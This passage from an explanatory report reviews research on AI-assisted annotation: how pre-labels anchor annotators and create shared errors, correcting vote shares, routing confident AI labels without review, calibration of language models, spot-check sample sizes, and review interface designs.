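| Items on which all three are wrong | 1.3% | 0.05% |

The assisted annotators agree more, but their majority vote is much less accurate. Their kappa is also higher, so checking it doesn't reveal the problem. Adding annotators improves the majority vote slowly, and even with 11 assisted annotators it would be right on only 95.1% of items.

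The example also favors assisted annotators, because it treats every AI error as equally easy to miss. In the emissions experiment, annotators missed the figure that broke the rules far more often than the wrong digits. Suppose that everyone catches half of the 20 errors, but that each annotator has an 80% chance of missing each of the other 10. Each person is still 92% accurate. Agreement between two of them rises to 96.8%, but the accuracy of a majority of three falls to 91.0%, below that of a single annotator, because adding annotators makes the majority more likely to accept an error that most people miss.

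Unassisted annotators work from the same blurry photographs and unclear guidelines, so their errors are never fully independent and the real gap is probably smaller than in the table. Disagreement between assisted annotators is still a useful warning. In the example, they disagree only when the pre-label is wrong.

### Fewer random errors, more systematic ones

Fort and Sagot (2010), in *Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development*, studied how pre-labels change the kind of mistakes people make. Two annotators labelled every word in 50 English newspaper sentences with its part of speech, such as noun or past participle. They later relabelled the same sentences, starting with labels from a 96.4% accurate tagger for one half and an 81.6% accurate tagger for the other. The agreement scores use a coefficient similar to kappa.

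| | Accuracy of annotator 1 | Accuracy of annotator 2 | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences 1–25, by hand | 98.4% | 94.1% | 0.947 (all 50 sentences) |
| Sentences 1–25, better tagger | 98.2% | 97.1% | 0.983 |
| Sentences 26–50, by hand | 98.1% | 94.6% | 0.947 (all 50 sentences) |
| Sentences 26–50, weaker tagger | 95.8% | 95.2% | 0.944 |

With the better tagger, agreement rose partly because the less accurate annotator made about half as many errors. Agreement hardly changed with the weaker tagger, even though annotator 1 made more than twice as many errors as before. Fort and Sagot attribute these extra errors to lapses in concentration.

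Annotator 1's errors were less random and more systematic with the better tagger's help than by hand. A typical systematic error was to label a past participle as an adjective, which the tagger also tended to do. Annotator 1 made this error four times with the tagger's help but, according to the published error counts, at most once by hand. Annotator 2 already made it without help. Annotator 1 therefore seems to have picked up the error from the tagger, and because Annotator 2 shared it, this can raise their agreement without making either of them more accurate.

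These are small numbers from two people who had seen the sentences before. Fort and Sagot also found that some of annotator 1's labels were better than the reference labels. But the type of error changed as one would expect if annotators sometimes accept the tagger's mistakes. Both annotators said they concentrated more without pre-labels, but also felt more likely to overlook something.

### Agreement on ambiguous videos

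*Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* tested pre-labels on a task that, unlike part-of-speech tagging, often has no right answer. Its 18 annotators divided videos, many of them surveillance footage, into segments, named what was happening in each segment and marked it as normal or abnormal. Three people labelled each of the 30 videos with pre-labels and three labelled it without them, for a total of 180 sessions.

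Pre-labels cut the average time from 190 to 146 seconds, or 23% (95% confidence interval 12% to 33%). The researchers measured agreement with adjusted mutual information, which is 1 when two people divide and label a video identically and about 0 when they match only by chance.

| | Without pre-labels | With pre-labels |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement between annotators | 0.62 | 0.67 |
| Agreement with the consensus | 0.63 | 0.64 |
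| Spread of start times | 1.10 | 0.80 |
| Spread of end times | 2.10 | 1.21 |
| Variance in the number of segments | 0.72 | 1.26 |
| Diversity of activity labels (entropy) | 1.18 | 1.17 |
| Diversity of normal/abnormal labels (entropy) | 0.64 | 0.60 |

Annotators with pre-labels agreed more, apparently because they placed the start and end of each event closer to where other annotators did. Their choice of labels varied almost as much as it did among annotators without pre-labels, and the number of segments they used varied more. They kept only 24% of the proposed segments unchanged, relabelled half of them and switched 32% between normal and abnormal.

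In an earlier version of the paper, *An Evaluation of Hybrid Annotation Workflows on High-Ambiguity Spatiotemporal Video Footage* (2025), Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and colleagues concluded from the similar consensus scores that the suggestions did not distort annotators' judgement. The 2026 version reports only that there was no large overall shift away from the consensus. That caution is justified because the consensus combined the labels of all six annotators of each video. If the three assisted annotators had all followed the same wrong suggestion, they would have supplied half of the votes. A better test would compare assisted labels with a consensus of only the three unassisted annotators.

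Similar diversity doesn't rule out a shift in opinion either. If two out of three people call a scene abnormal without pre-labels and only one out of three does with them, the majority has changed but the entropy is the same. Some evidence also suggests that the labels moved closer to how the model represents the videos. Measured with the type of image model that had produced the suggestions, assisted annotators' segments formed more distinct groups than unassisted annotators' segments in 25 of the 30 videos. The researchers note that this could mean either tidier boundaries or anchoring.

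The results of the video study and the part-of-speech study are compatible. Fort and Sagot had reference labels, so they could see mistakes that annotators shared. In the video study, such mistakes would have looked like agreement.

### When is disagreement useful?

Whether more uniform labels are better depends on why annotators disagreed. If two people draw the edge of a truck five pixels apart, the difference is noise, and a pre-drawn box that brings their labels together removes it. Uniformity also helps when a project has a clear rule that people apply inconsistently, such as drawing one box around a scratch instead of two.

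Assisted annotators can agree and still be wrong. If they all leave a detector's loose box unchanged, their boxes will match exactly but share the same error. Averaging the boxes won't correct it, whereas averaging boxes from unassisted annotators would cancel out much of their random error.

Disagreement is worth keeping when an item is ambiguous or people can reasonably interpret it differently. If six out of ten people think a distant shape in the quarry is a truck and four think it is a wheel loader, the split shows that the photograph is ambiguous. Some datasets record the split as a "soft label", here 60% truck and 40% wheel loader. If all ten choose "truck" because a pre-label suggested it, the dataset will show a certainty that they didn't have on their own. In the conversations about vaccines, a suggested tag could similarly hide that readers understood a speaker differently.

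The same annotation can contain both kinds of disagreement. In the videos, a small difference in when annotators mark the end of an event is probably noise, but a difference over whether the event is abnormal may reflect their views of acceptable behaviour. Researchers could tell the two apart by having the same people label some items twice without AI help. Random slips should change between the two rounds, while real differences in interpretation should mostly persist.

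### Correcting for the pull of a pre-label

If researchers know how strongly pre-labels sway annotators, they can try to estimate how the annotators would have voted without pre-labels. Schmarje, Grossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Label Smarter, Not Harder*, developed CleverLabel to do this for ambiguous images. Seeing a proposed class raised the share of annotators who chose it by 5 to 6 percentage points in three of four image datasets and by 12 in the other.

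Let B be the share of annotators who would choose the proposed class without seeing the proposal, and A the share who choose it after seeing it. CleverLabel assumes that

A = δ + (m − δ) × B

Here δ is the share who would accept a proposal that nobody would have chosen alone, and m is the share who would accept one that everybody would have chosen. Schmarje and colleagues set m to 0.99. Solving for B gives the corrected share:

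B = (A − δ) / (m − δ)

Suppose δ is 0.4. If 60% of annotators choose "truck" after seeing it proposed and the rest choose "wheel loader", the corrected share for "truck" is 0.2 / 0.59, or 34%. "Wheel loader" gets the other 66% and becomes the majority label. If 90% had chosen "truck", the correction would lower its share only to 85%. Proposing a class raises its share most when few annotators would have chosen it on their own.

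Estimates of δ from the four datasets ranged from 10% to 58%, so a value from one project may be badly wrong for another. Schmarje and colleagues assumed that projects wouldn't know δ precisely and used 10% by default. With that value, CleverLabel removed between 20% and 65% of the shift towards the proposed class. CleverLabel also blends in information about which classes people usually confuse. This helps most with up to about ten labels per image, while the correction for δ needs about 20. *Annotating Ambiguous Images* (2023) recommends blending even when annotators saw no proposals.

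The correction can't fix an error that everyone accepted. If A is 100%, the formula gives a value slightly above 1, which the method caps at 1. The correction also adjusts only the vote shares and can't identify which annotators changed their minds.

In *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) directly measured how much a proposed class influences annotators while relabelling four widely used image datasets. At least 11 people chose a class for each box, with a proposed class shown first. For samples of 1,000 objects, another 11 people then labelled the same boxes without a proposal. The table shows the average share of votes for the proposed class.

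| Objects | Without proposal | With proposal | After correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen objects (COCO) | 73% | 90% | 81% |
| Accessories (COCO) | 77% | 91% | 85% |
| Everyday scenes (Pascal VOC) | 85% | 92% | 88% |
| Street scenes (Cityscapes) | 83% | 89% | 88% |
| People (COCO) | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| Street scenes (KITTI) | 89% | 87% | 87% |

The proposal made a large difference for kitchen objects and none for people, perhaps because kitchen objects are easier to confuse. Some of the difference may have come from the order in which annotators saw the objects. Those without proposals saw all classes shuffled together, so they could not get into a rhythm of confirming one class after another. The higher share of votes isn't necessarily a mistake, because a proposal might help people recognise a blurry fork.

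Asking annotators without showing a proposal took about twice as long, so Penquitt and colleagues did it only for samples and used them to adjust the correction for the rest. For some classes they chose a simpler version, which multiplies the proposed class's votes by a factor below 1 and rescales the total to 100%. For kitchen objects, the correction removed 57% of the shift but reduced the distance between the two groups' full vote distributions for each object by only about 9%. Some of that distance is chance variation between two groups of 11 people, but the result suggests that a correction can fix the average without restoring the votes on individual objects.

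### What models learn from shared errors

Random labelling errors partly cancel out in training, but systematic errors push a model in the same direction, so it can learn them as if they were rules. If annotators keep accepting a tagger's error of labelling past participles as adjectives, the next tagger trained on their labels will probably make the same error. A model trained on inflated vote shares may also become too confident about ambiguous objects.

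The effect on testing is easier to measure. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) created three sets of test labels for the grammar of the same 360 sentences. For one set, a person analysed each sentence from scratch and another person reviewed the result. For the other two, people corrected a parser's output, from Turbo for one set and RBG for the other, without being told where it came from. The table shows the share of words for which each parser found both the correct link and the correct function.

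| Source of the test labels | Turbo's score | RBG's score |
|---|---|---|
| Human analysis, reviewed | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo's output, corrected | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG's output, corrected | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The parsers did equally well on the human labels, but each beat the other by three to four points on labels that people had made by correcting its output. A team that compared them on either corrected set would have wrongly favored the parser whose output had been corrected. GPT-4's F1 rose in the same way in the tagging experiment.

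The corrected labels were also worse on average. Other annotators, who didn't know where the labels came from, judged the cases where the sets disagreed. When the disagreement was about which word another word depends on, they preferred the human labels to the corrected Turbo labels in 64% of cases and to the corrected RBG labels in 61%. This loss of quality may not occur everywhere, since pre-labels made almost no difference to accuracy in the Czech treebank study.

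Each parser also scored two to three points higher on labels made from the other parser's output than on the human labels. Berzak and colleagues attribute this to tendencies that the two parsers share. Pre-labelling a test set with a different model from the one being tested would reduce the unfair advantage, but scores could still be too high.

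## What happens when the AI labels most items without review?

When people review every pre-label, they spend time on every item. Routing avoids this by having the AI label everything, accepting its labels as final where it seems reliable, and having people label the rest. For example, if the model is 98% confident that the message about dropped calls belongs under "Network Complaints", that label would become final without review, while a message that just reads "Not again!" would go to a person.

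A project needs a way to decide which AI labels to keep without review. *Double Triangle Annotation* (2026) describes using the model's confidence as the most common method, but uses agreement between several models instead.

### The arithmetic of routing

Final accuracy is an average over the two groups of items:

final accuracy = share kept × AI's accuracy on kept items + share sent to people × people's accuracy on those items

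Suppose the AI labels 80% of the items without review, with 97% accuracy, and people label the other 20% with 85% accuracy. Overall accuracy is 0.8 × 0.97 + 0.2 × 0.85, or 94.6%. Of the 5.4 errors in every 100 labels, 2.4 come from the AI and 3 come from people.

Whether the human annotators were worth paying depends on how accurately the AI would have labeled the items sent to them. If it would have labeled 60% of those items correctly, the AI alone would have reached 89.6% accuracy on the whole dataset, so routing items to people added 5 percentage points. At 90%, the AI alone would have reached 95.6%, so using people lowered the dataset's accuracy.

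The table keeps the AI's overall accuracy at 89.6% and changes the other assumptions.

| | AI's accuracy on the 80% it keeps | People's accuracy on the other 20% | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence separates easy from hard items | 97% | 85% | 94.6% |
| The same, but people also find the hard items hard | 97% | 70% | 91.6% |
| Confidence is unrelated to accuracy | 89.6% | 85% | 88.7% |

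In the last row, the AI in effect labels a random 80% of the items without review, and the result is slightly worse than using no people.

### Does the AI know which of its labels are right?

A model is well calibrated if about 90% of the labels it assigns with 90% confidence are correct. Researchers often measure this by grouping items by confidence and averaging the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups, which gives the expected calibration error.

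*Evaluating Decision Models for Text Annotation in Computational Social Science* (Ibrahim and Zaki, 2026) compared 22 models on 18 tasks, such as labelling emotions, political leaning or misinformation. The table shows five models' medians over the 15 main tasks. Jev is a cheap commercial model that only answers multiple-choice questions.

| Model | Calibration error | Items with at least 90% confidence | Accuracy on those items |
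|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.066 | 26% | 86% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.073 | 19% | 95% |
| Jev | 0.157 | 38% | 82% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.233 | 76% | 74% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 0.333 | 86% | 64% |

The same confidence threshold gives very different results for different models. A project that kept every label with at least 90% confidence would have kept few of Fable 5.1's labels, and nearly all of those would have been right. It would have kept most of Luna's labels, and about a third of those would have been wrong.

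The reliability of the AI's confidence also varies by task. Jev was right on 97.5% of its confident labels for figurative language. For empathy in conversations between people offering each other support, it was at least 90% confident on 78% of the items but right on only 38% of those, almost the same as its accuracy on all items (37%). The researchers had expected its confidence to be least trustworthy on Indian English dialect, but Jev was the best calibrated of all the models on that task. They recommend testing confidence against a small gold standard for each new task, which seems right given how poor their own prediction was.

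Models can also be underconfident. *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication with human-in-the-loop evidence-calibrated selection* (2026) estimated the error rate among patients whose treatment histories nobody had reviewed yet. The actual rate fell below 5% once reviewers had covered about 63% of the patients, but estimates based on the language model's own confidence stayed above 5% until they had covered 84%. A project relying on those estimates would have reviewed about a fifth of the patients unnecessarily. A calibrated score tracked the actual errors closely.

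With a strict limit on errors, people may still have to do most of the work, even if the AI's confidence score is useful. *When Can We Trust LLM Graders?* (2026) tested language models on grading students' answers. With a 5% error limit, only 11% to 20% of the grades could be accepted automatically, even in the best runs. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) offers ways to choose which labels to check. These methods limit the error rate even if confidence scores are badly calibrated, though calibrating the scores first saved more checks.

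Agreement between models can be a better sign that a label is correct than one model's confidence. *TRAE* (2026), a system for labelling text about companies' environmental and social record, was best calibrated when it required all of its models to agree and to be highly confident. But *IFRS Compliance Verification* (2026) points out that language models can make the same mistakes because they share training data, much as annotators can when they share a pre-label. If all the models have learned the same misconception, they will agree on the wrong label and no person will review it.

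### How much human work does routing remove?

*A Case Study of Scalable Content Annotation Using Multi-LLM Consensus* (Yuan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used agreement between language models to decide which items to send for human review. It set four increasingly difficult tasks using 2,770 pieces of computer code in 277 languages. The first was to decide whether the code was JavaScript, and the second whether it was for web development. The third was to choose one of five categories, such as "database", and the fourth was to invent a category for code that fitted none of them.

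Two models labelled each item, and a third joined in when they disagreed. A person chose the label when all three differed, or when only two agreed and their confidence was below 0.8. The person could see the models' answers and reasoning.

| | JavaScript or not | Web development or not | Five categories | New categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Items a person reviewed | 0% | 6.7% | 33.3% | 67.2% |
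| Reported cut in workload | 100% | 92% | 66% | 32% |
| Accuracy when all models agreed | 99.1% | 95.2% | 91.5% | 83.6% |
| Accuracy of reviewed items | not applicable | 96.7% | 100% | 96.0% |
| Final accuracy | 98.1% | 95.5% | 94.1% | 85.5% |

People labeled the items that the models disagreed on more accurately than the models labeled the items they agreed on. On the five-category task, all the remaining errors were in labels that nobody had reviewed. The people may have had an advantage, though, because the developers who wrote the reference labels could also use AI tools and might have made the same choices as them for the same reasons.

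The figures in the last column are inconsistent. If 67.2% of the labels were 96.0% accurate and the rest were 83.6% accurate, final accuracy would be 91.9%, well above the reported 85.5%. One possible explanation is that labels accepted on a confident two-to-one vote, which the 83.6% leaves out, were much less accurate. The task also had only 201 items, and the models often used different names for the same idea, such as "hardware description" and "HDL programming".

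Tavakoli and Zamani (2025), in *Reliable Annotations with Less Effort*, report cutting human effort by 24% to 45% with no considerable loss of quality, but their design can't support the claim about quality. Four language models rated the questions that a search engine asks to clarify a vague query, using five scales, each from 1 to 5. The system accepted the majority rating if the models' average confidence was high and their confidence levels were similar. The researchers chose the thresholds using 10% of the data.

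No annotators took part. Each flagged item received its existing crowd rating, which was also the gold standard, so the "human" share was 100% correct by construction. All the errors must therefore be in the ratings the system accepted. The published counts imply that only about 30% to 50% of these matched the crowd's rating, depending on the scale. Many of the others missed by a single point, but with so few exact matches, the system had not found the easy items.

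The largest system is in use at TikTok. *Towards Autopilot Labeling for Short Video Content Governance* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes three levels of automation beyond manual labelling. At the first, a classifier learns from one to five million videos that people have labelled. At the second, a general model reads the guidelines and labels videos without being trained on labelled videos. At the third, an AI agent can also look up earlier cases, consult longer definitions and zoom in on part of a frame.

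The system accepts a label if the estimated probability of a violation is above an upper threshold or below a lower one. A person reviews videos in between, and a second person decides if the first disagrees with the model. Human labour fell by 27% for sexually suggestive videos, 52% for clickbait and 85% for misleading promotions. These figures compare kinds of content, so they don't measure how much each level of automation saved.

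More automation did not always produce better labels. For poor-quality videos, the first-level classifier was 94% accurate and the agent was 87% accurate. Using the agent only for the classifier's uncertain cases raised accuracy to 96%. A routing system can have several automated stages, with people seeing only the items that remain unresolved after the last one.

Chen and colleagues define the saving as the largest share of videos the AI can label without making overall quality worse than manual labelling. For sexually suggestive content, manual labels had an F1 of only 0.73, so the AI did not have to be very accurate to match them. However, the system's checkers sample accepted AI labels as often as human labels.

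### Training a classifier on labels nobody reviewed

If labels are used only to train a model, some errors may not matter. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?*, Hakimi, Hirlimann and colleagues (2026) collected German comments on political parties' TikTok accounts and used a language model to select 25,974 about immigration. GPT-5.2 labelled all of these as hostile to immigrants or not, for $28. Crowdworkers labelled 3,800 of them for training, for $316. The researchers trained four small language models on each set of labels and tested them on comments that three or more people had labelled.

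Three of the four classifiers did better when trained on GPT-5.2's larger set than on the human set, by 0.024 to 0.045 in F1 averaged over the two classes. The fourth did slightly worse. With 3,800 labels from each source, three classifiers did about equally well on either set and one did better on GPT-5.2's, so part of GPT-5.2's advantage came from being able to label more comments. Only one person had labelled each training comment. Taking the majority label from several people would probably have produced better training data, at a higher price.

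People also labelled 5,000 of the comments, and they confirmed only 61% of those GPT-5.2 had marked as hostile. They often disagreed with each other too, but a dataset can evidently be good enough for training and still be a poor record of which comments are hostile.

The classifiers trained on GPT-5.2's labels had the same balance of false alarms and misses as those trained on human labels, but they were more confident when wrong. They made 11% to 30% of their errors with over 90% confidence, compared with 2% to 14% for the classifiers trained on human labels. A project that sent only low-confidence comments to moderators would therefore catch fewer of their errors.

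GPT-5.2 also found hostility in comments about border control 49 percentage points more often than people did, a gap that does not show up in the averages. The wording of the task changed the results too. When the researchers asked one overall question, instead of asking first whether a comment referred to immigrants or immigration and then whether it portrayed them negatively, the share marked as hostile rose from 22% to 30%. Nobody would notice such a shift in unreviewed labels without a sample labeled by people for comparison.

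### What is left for annotators

Routing removes the items that are easy for the AI, and the rest are often hard for people too, as *On the Limitations of Simulating Active Learning* (2023) notes. In *dopanim* (2024), a study of photographs of animals that look alike, people took almost a second longer on images about which a model was uncertain than on randomly chosen ones. In *Transfer and Active Learning for Dissonance Detection* (2023), annotators rated texts likely to belong to a rare category as the most difficult, followed by those on which the model was most uncertain. They took almost a second longer on the texts likely to be in the rare category than the average of 12.6 seconds.

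These differences are modest, but they make the share of time saved smaller than the share of items removed. Suppose that 80 of 100 items are easy and take 10 seconds each, and the other 20 take 25 seconds each. Labelling everything takes 1,300 seconds. If the AI labels all the easy items, people still need 500 seconds for the rest, so removing 80% of the items saves 62% of the time.

A literature search found no study that measured how demanding annotators find their work under routing. Yuan and colleagues base their workload measure on the share of items people review, and Tavakoli and Zamani's "human effort" is the same kind of count. Neither measure includes how long annotators worked or how they felt. The difference between counting items and measuring demand matters most for people who label full time, because when the AI takes 80% of the items, they will still work a full day, all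 of it on the hardest 20%. They may find this exhausting, or more interesting than confirming obvious answers. To find out, researchers could give two groups sessions of equal length, one with routed items and one with a random mix, and compare their NASA-TLX scores.

Seeing mostly borderline cases could also change annotators' standards. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes experiments in which people who got no feedback widened their idea of a category as its members became rarer. If the AI removes most clear violations, moderators might similarly start to count milder videos as violations. This is an extrapolation, but a project could test for it by mixing some clear cases back in.

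### Rare errors in spot checks

Annotators may also check a random sample of the labels the AI kept. In the first example, those labels were 97% accurate, so a checker would encounter about three errors in 100 items. The closest research to this task is on visual search, where people look for rare targets such as weapons in luggage or tumours in scans.

Caruso and colleagues combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. In each, people searched for targets under two conditions: one where about half of the images contained a target, and one where few did, usually 2% to 5%. Errors are about as rare in labels that are 95% to 98% accurate. When targets were rare, people were much more inclined to answer that no target was present (a standardised difference of 1.80), but their ability to tell targets from other objects did not change significantly. They seem to have demanded more evidence before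 reporting a target, and so missed more targets.

In a simulated luggage experiment described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, the share of targets that people missed was four times as high when targets appeared in 1% of bags as when they appeared in 50%. Trained radiologists and airport screeners show the same effect. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) attributes most such misses to drifting attention. This sounds more like the decline in vigilance described earlier than a change in standards, though both could contribute.

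The tendency to miss rare targets is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that one group of researchers tried seven remedies, including slowing responses and having people search in pairs. The only one that helped was giving people short bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also caused more false alarms.

Spot checks may be affected less than these experiments suggest. The effect was stronger when people learned after each image whether they had been right, and checkers rarely get that feedback. Small studies also reported larger effects, so the average is probably too high. Comparing a label with a message also differs from searching a crowded image, although looking for a missed cone in an image of a quarry is much the same as the task in the experiments.

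### How many items to check

If a share e of the kept labels is wrong, the chance of finding no errors in n random items is (1 − e)ⁿ. With an error rate of 1% and 300 items, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. A random sample of 300 with no errors therefore puts the error rate below about 1% with 95% confidence. For other sample sizes with no errors, this upper limit is approximately 3 / n.

This assumes that the checker catches every error. If the checker catches only a share d of them, the limit rises to about 3 / (n × d).

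| Random items checked, no errors found | Upper limit if the checker catches every error | Upper limit if the checker misses 40% |
|---|---|---|
| 24 | 11.7% | 19.6% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 4.9% |
| 300 | 1.0% | 1.7% |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 0.5% |

The first row comes from *AI-assisted Protocol Information Extraction For Improved Accuracy and Efficiency* (2026), in which two experts confirmed all 24 randomly chosen labels taken from plans for clinical trials and 35 of the 40 labels with the lowest confidence. The researchers concluded that their method was about as accurate as having two people label everything independently, but finding no errors in 24 labels doesn't rule out an error rate of 11%.

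The sample has to come from the labels the AI kept. A project learns little about the errors the AI made with high confidence if it adds items that people have already labelled or checks only low-confidence items. A random sample can also miss a problem confined to one topic. If border control made up 1% of the kept comments, a sample of 300 would contain about three of them. To show that the error rate on border control is below 1%, the project would have to check about 300 comments on that topic.

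## Which designs make annotators catch more errors?

When people review the AI's labels, the design of the review can change how many errors they catch. For example, an interface can highlight doubtful labels, or hide the AI's answer until the annotator has given their own. Researchers have tested some of these designs on labelling, but others only on other kinds of decisions.

### Colouring the uncertain boxes

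The confidence score in many labelling tools covers only an object's class, so it doesn't help annotators find badly placed boxes. A detector can give the class "truck" a high score even when its estimate of where the truck ends is uncertain. Kassem Sbeyti, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *From Model Uncertainty to Human Attention*, used a detector that also estimates its uncertainty about each edge of a box. Their interface averages the four estimates and colours the box's border from blue (certain) to red (uncertain).

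Each of 120 crowdworkers reviewed 15 street scenes, for 1,800 reviews in total. Everyone could move and resize the boxes but not change their classes. Only half of the workers saw the colours, and they were told to pay particular attention to red boxes but still check the others. Three of the researchers had redrawn the reference boxes because the dataset's own labels were loose and incomplete.

| Boxes | Average overlap (IoU) with the reference boxes |
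|---|---|
| Dataset's original labels | 84.7% |
| Detector's output | 86.9% |
| Corrected without colours | 88.28% |
| Corrected with colours | 88.98% |

People without colours improved the detector's boxes by 1.4 points. Colours added another 0.70 points, increasing the improvement by about half. Workers with colours were also faster, taking 24.76 seconds per image compared with 26.69 without them. Ratings of mental load did not differ significantly, at 3.02 with colours and 3.23 without on a 6-point scale.

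The colours seem to have changed where people put their effort, but not the amount of effort they made. With colours, workers were more likely to edit boxes where the detector's uncertainty was high, whereas without them they were more likely to edit boxes where it was low, many of which were already well placed.

The results are weaker under stricter analyses. The main tests were one-tailed, so they counted only differences in the predicted direction. In a two-tailed model that allowed for differences between workers, the gain in overlap was still significant (p = 0.030), but the time saving was not (p = 0.086). When the researchers also controlled for the quality of the detector's boxes, the gain in overlap fell from 0.70 to 0.40 points and was no longer significant (p = 0.136).

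Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues attribute this drop to easy images, where colours can't help much. A chance difference between the groups seems more likely. Each worker saw a random 15 of 97 images, and if both groups had started with equally good boxes, controlling for starting quality would hardly have changed the estimate. On the medium and difficult images, the gain remained after the same control (0.55 points, p = 0.040), so the colours probably help a little on harder images.

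Colours could also make annotators miss errors if the detector is confident about a badly placed box. Workers who saw colours edited blue boxes less often than workers who didn't. Suppose 14 of 100 boxes are badly placed, and annotators fix half of them without colours. With colours, they fix 80% of the bad red boxes and 20% of the bad blue ones. If ten of the 14 are red, they fix about nine boxes instead of seven. If only four are red, they fix about five.

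*Designing Human-AI Collaboration* (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2026) suggests that this risk is real: in a fact-checking experiment, people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction. Kassem Sbeyti and colleagues do not report how many badly placed blue boxes each group left alone. They recommend asking annotators to review some blue boxes and tracking how often the annotators correct them. The colours also can't mark objects that the detector missed, and the overlap score covered only objects that it found.

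### Verifier scores, explanations and confidence scores

*Human-LLM Collaborative Annotation Through Effective Verification of LLM Labels* (Wang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) uses a second model, a verifier, to choose which labels people should check. A language model first labels each text and explains its choice. The verifier then scores the label using features of the text, the label and the explanation, and people relabel the items with the lowest scores. In tests, the verifier was better at finding wrong labels than a measure based on the language model's own confidence.

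The researchers at Megagon Labs who developed this form of routing also tested what people should see when they relabel an item. Annotators saw either no AI output, the AI's label alone, or the label with the AI's explanation. The lab reports that annotators were most accurate with both label and explanation when judging how two sentences relate logically, but the differences were not significant when they identified a text's stance on an issue.

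More AI assistance made annotators more accurate when the AI was right, but wrong labels made them less accurate, and explanations did not fix this. This is a problem for the method because a good verifier sends people the items that the AI probably got wrong. The better the verifier is at finding errors, the stronger the case for hiding the AI's label from the person who relabels the item.

*Model-in-the-Loop (MILO)* (Wang, Stevens and colleagues, 2024) describes Meta's test of another display on professional annotators. For each of 1,187 comments on social media posts, two groups of 23 people answered eight yes/no questions, such as whether the comment was funny. One group saw a model's answers already selected, along with its confidence in each. This group was 12% faster, saving 3.17 seconds per comment (95% confidence interval 0.63 to 5.71). Its accuracy was 96.5%, against 96.3% for the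 group without the model.

Annotators took longer on comments where they disagreed with the model. *MILO* interprets this as a sign that professionals evaluate suggestions critically, but the same pattern would appear if annotators let most errors through and stopped only at the most obvious ones. Accuracy on the comments the model got wrong would settle the question, but the paper does not report it separately. The study also had no group that saw pre-selected answers without confidence scores, so the effect of the scores is unknown.

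### Deciding before seeing the AI's answer

If annotators have to give their own answer before they see the AI's, the AI can't anchor their first answer, but they have to do the full task on every item.

Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues (2022), in *Who Goes First?*, tested this by having 19 veterinary radiologists mark which of 33 findings were present in each of 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the AI's answers immediately, and eight saw them only after making a first decision, which they could then change. The experiment was on diagnosis, but marking findings as present or absent is much the same task as labelling images for a dataset.

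| | AI shown immediately | AI shown after a first decision |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, all findings | 91% | 90% |
| Accuracy when the AI was right | 96% | 94% |
| Accuracy when the AI was wrong | 62% | 66% |
| Average time per image | about 190 s | about 190 s |
| Images for which people found the AI useful | 36% | 17% |

The second and third rows cover only findings on which radiologists usually agree, because the reference labels are most reliable there. In those rows, deciding first lowered undercorrection from 38% to 34% and raised overcorrection from 4% to 6%. With so few people, both differences could be due to chance. If they are real, deciding first produces better labels only when the AI is right less than two-thirds of the time, and this AI was right on 94% of the findings.

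Radiologists who decided before seeing the AI's output later changed only 70 of their 10,560 decisions. Where the AI disagreed with them, they changed 5% of their decisions. The AI's flags had more influence on radiologists who saw them before deciding, but mainly on findings that did not need urgent care.

The researchers had expected deciding first to take longer, but it did not, possibly because both groups had to examine the X-ray for 33 findings anyway. Deciding first would probably slow annotators much more on tasks where pre-labels save most of their time, such as drawing outlines in steel images. The radiologists who decided first rated the task as slightly more demanding and stressful (4.4 against 3.8 out of 7), but the difference was not significant.

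The experts in *EduPanel* also gave their own ratings before they saw the AI's. They later changed 17% of their ratings where the AI was about right and 21% where the researchers had planted an error. On items without planted errors, their average error fell from 0.87 to 0.73 points on a 5-point scale. No group rated the videos twice without AI, so a second look could explain some of the improvement. The reference ratings also reflected the AI's comments. With references based only on the experts' first ratings, the improvement was 0.05 to 0.10 points.

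Experiments with lay people on other kinds of decisions have had mixed results. Fogliato and colleagues describe one in which deciding first slightly improved predictions, one in which it made no difference and one in which people relied less on wrong advice.

### Forced pauses and extra steps

A forced pause gives people time to look at the item before they see or accept the AI's answer. Fogliato and colleagues mention earlier research in which people either had to request the AI's answer or wait for a deliberately slow program to show it. Such designs improved performance and reduced reliance on AI, but they took more time and made people less willing to work with the AI. These tests covered other kinds of decisions, and a literature search found none on labelling.

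Pauses add more waiting time per extra error caught when errors are rare. Suppose a three-second pause on each pre-label lowers undercorrection from 40% to 30%. Over 10,000 pre-labels, the pauses add more than eight hours. If 10% of the pre-labels are wrong, annotators catch 100 more errors, or one for every five minutes of waiting. If 1% are wrong, they catch ten more, or one for every 50 minutes.

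It also matters whether accepting or correcting the AI's answer takes more work. Beck and colleagues found that annotators made fewer corrections when they had to type in the right value. Adding a step to acceptance, such as clicking on the table cell that supports the figure, should have the opposite effect, though it might also make people reject more correct figures. A bonus for accuracy made no clear difference in Beck and colleagues' experiment, so paying annotators more is not an obvious substitute.

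In Meta's second experiment, annotators had to do extra work with the AI's answer, and they still missed errors. Twenty annotators answered questions about 714 images, and ten of the annotators were given drafts from a language model. Those ten were told to use the draft as a starting point and write their own answer without copying it. They took 23% longer than the annotators without drafts. When auditors compared pairs of answers without knowing their source, they judged the assisted answer more helpful in 26% of pairs, the unassisted answer more helpful in 23%, and the rest tied.

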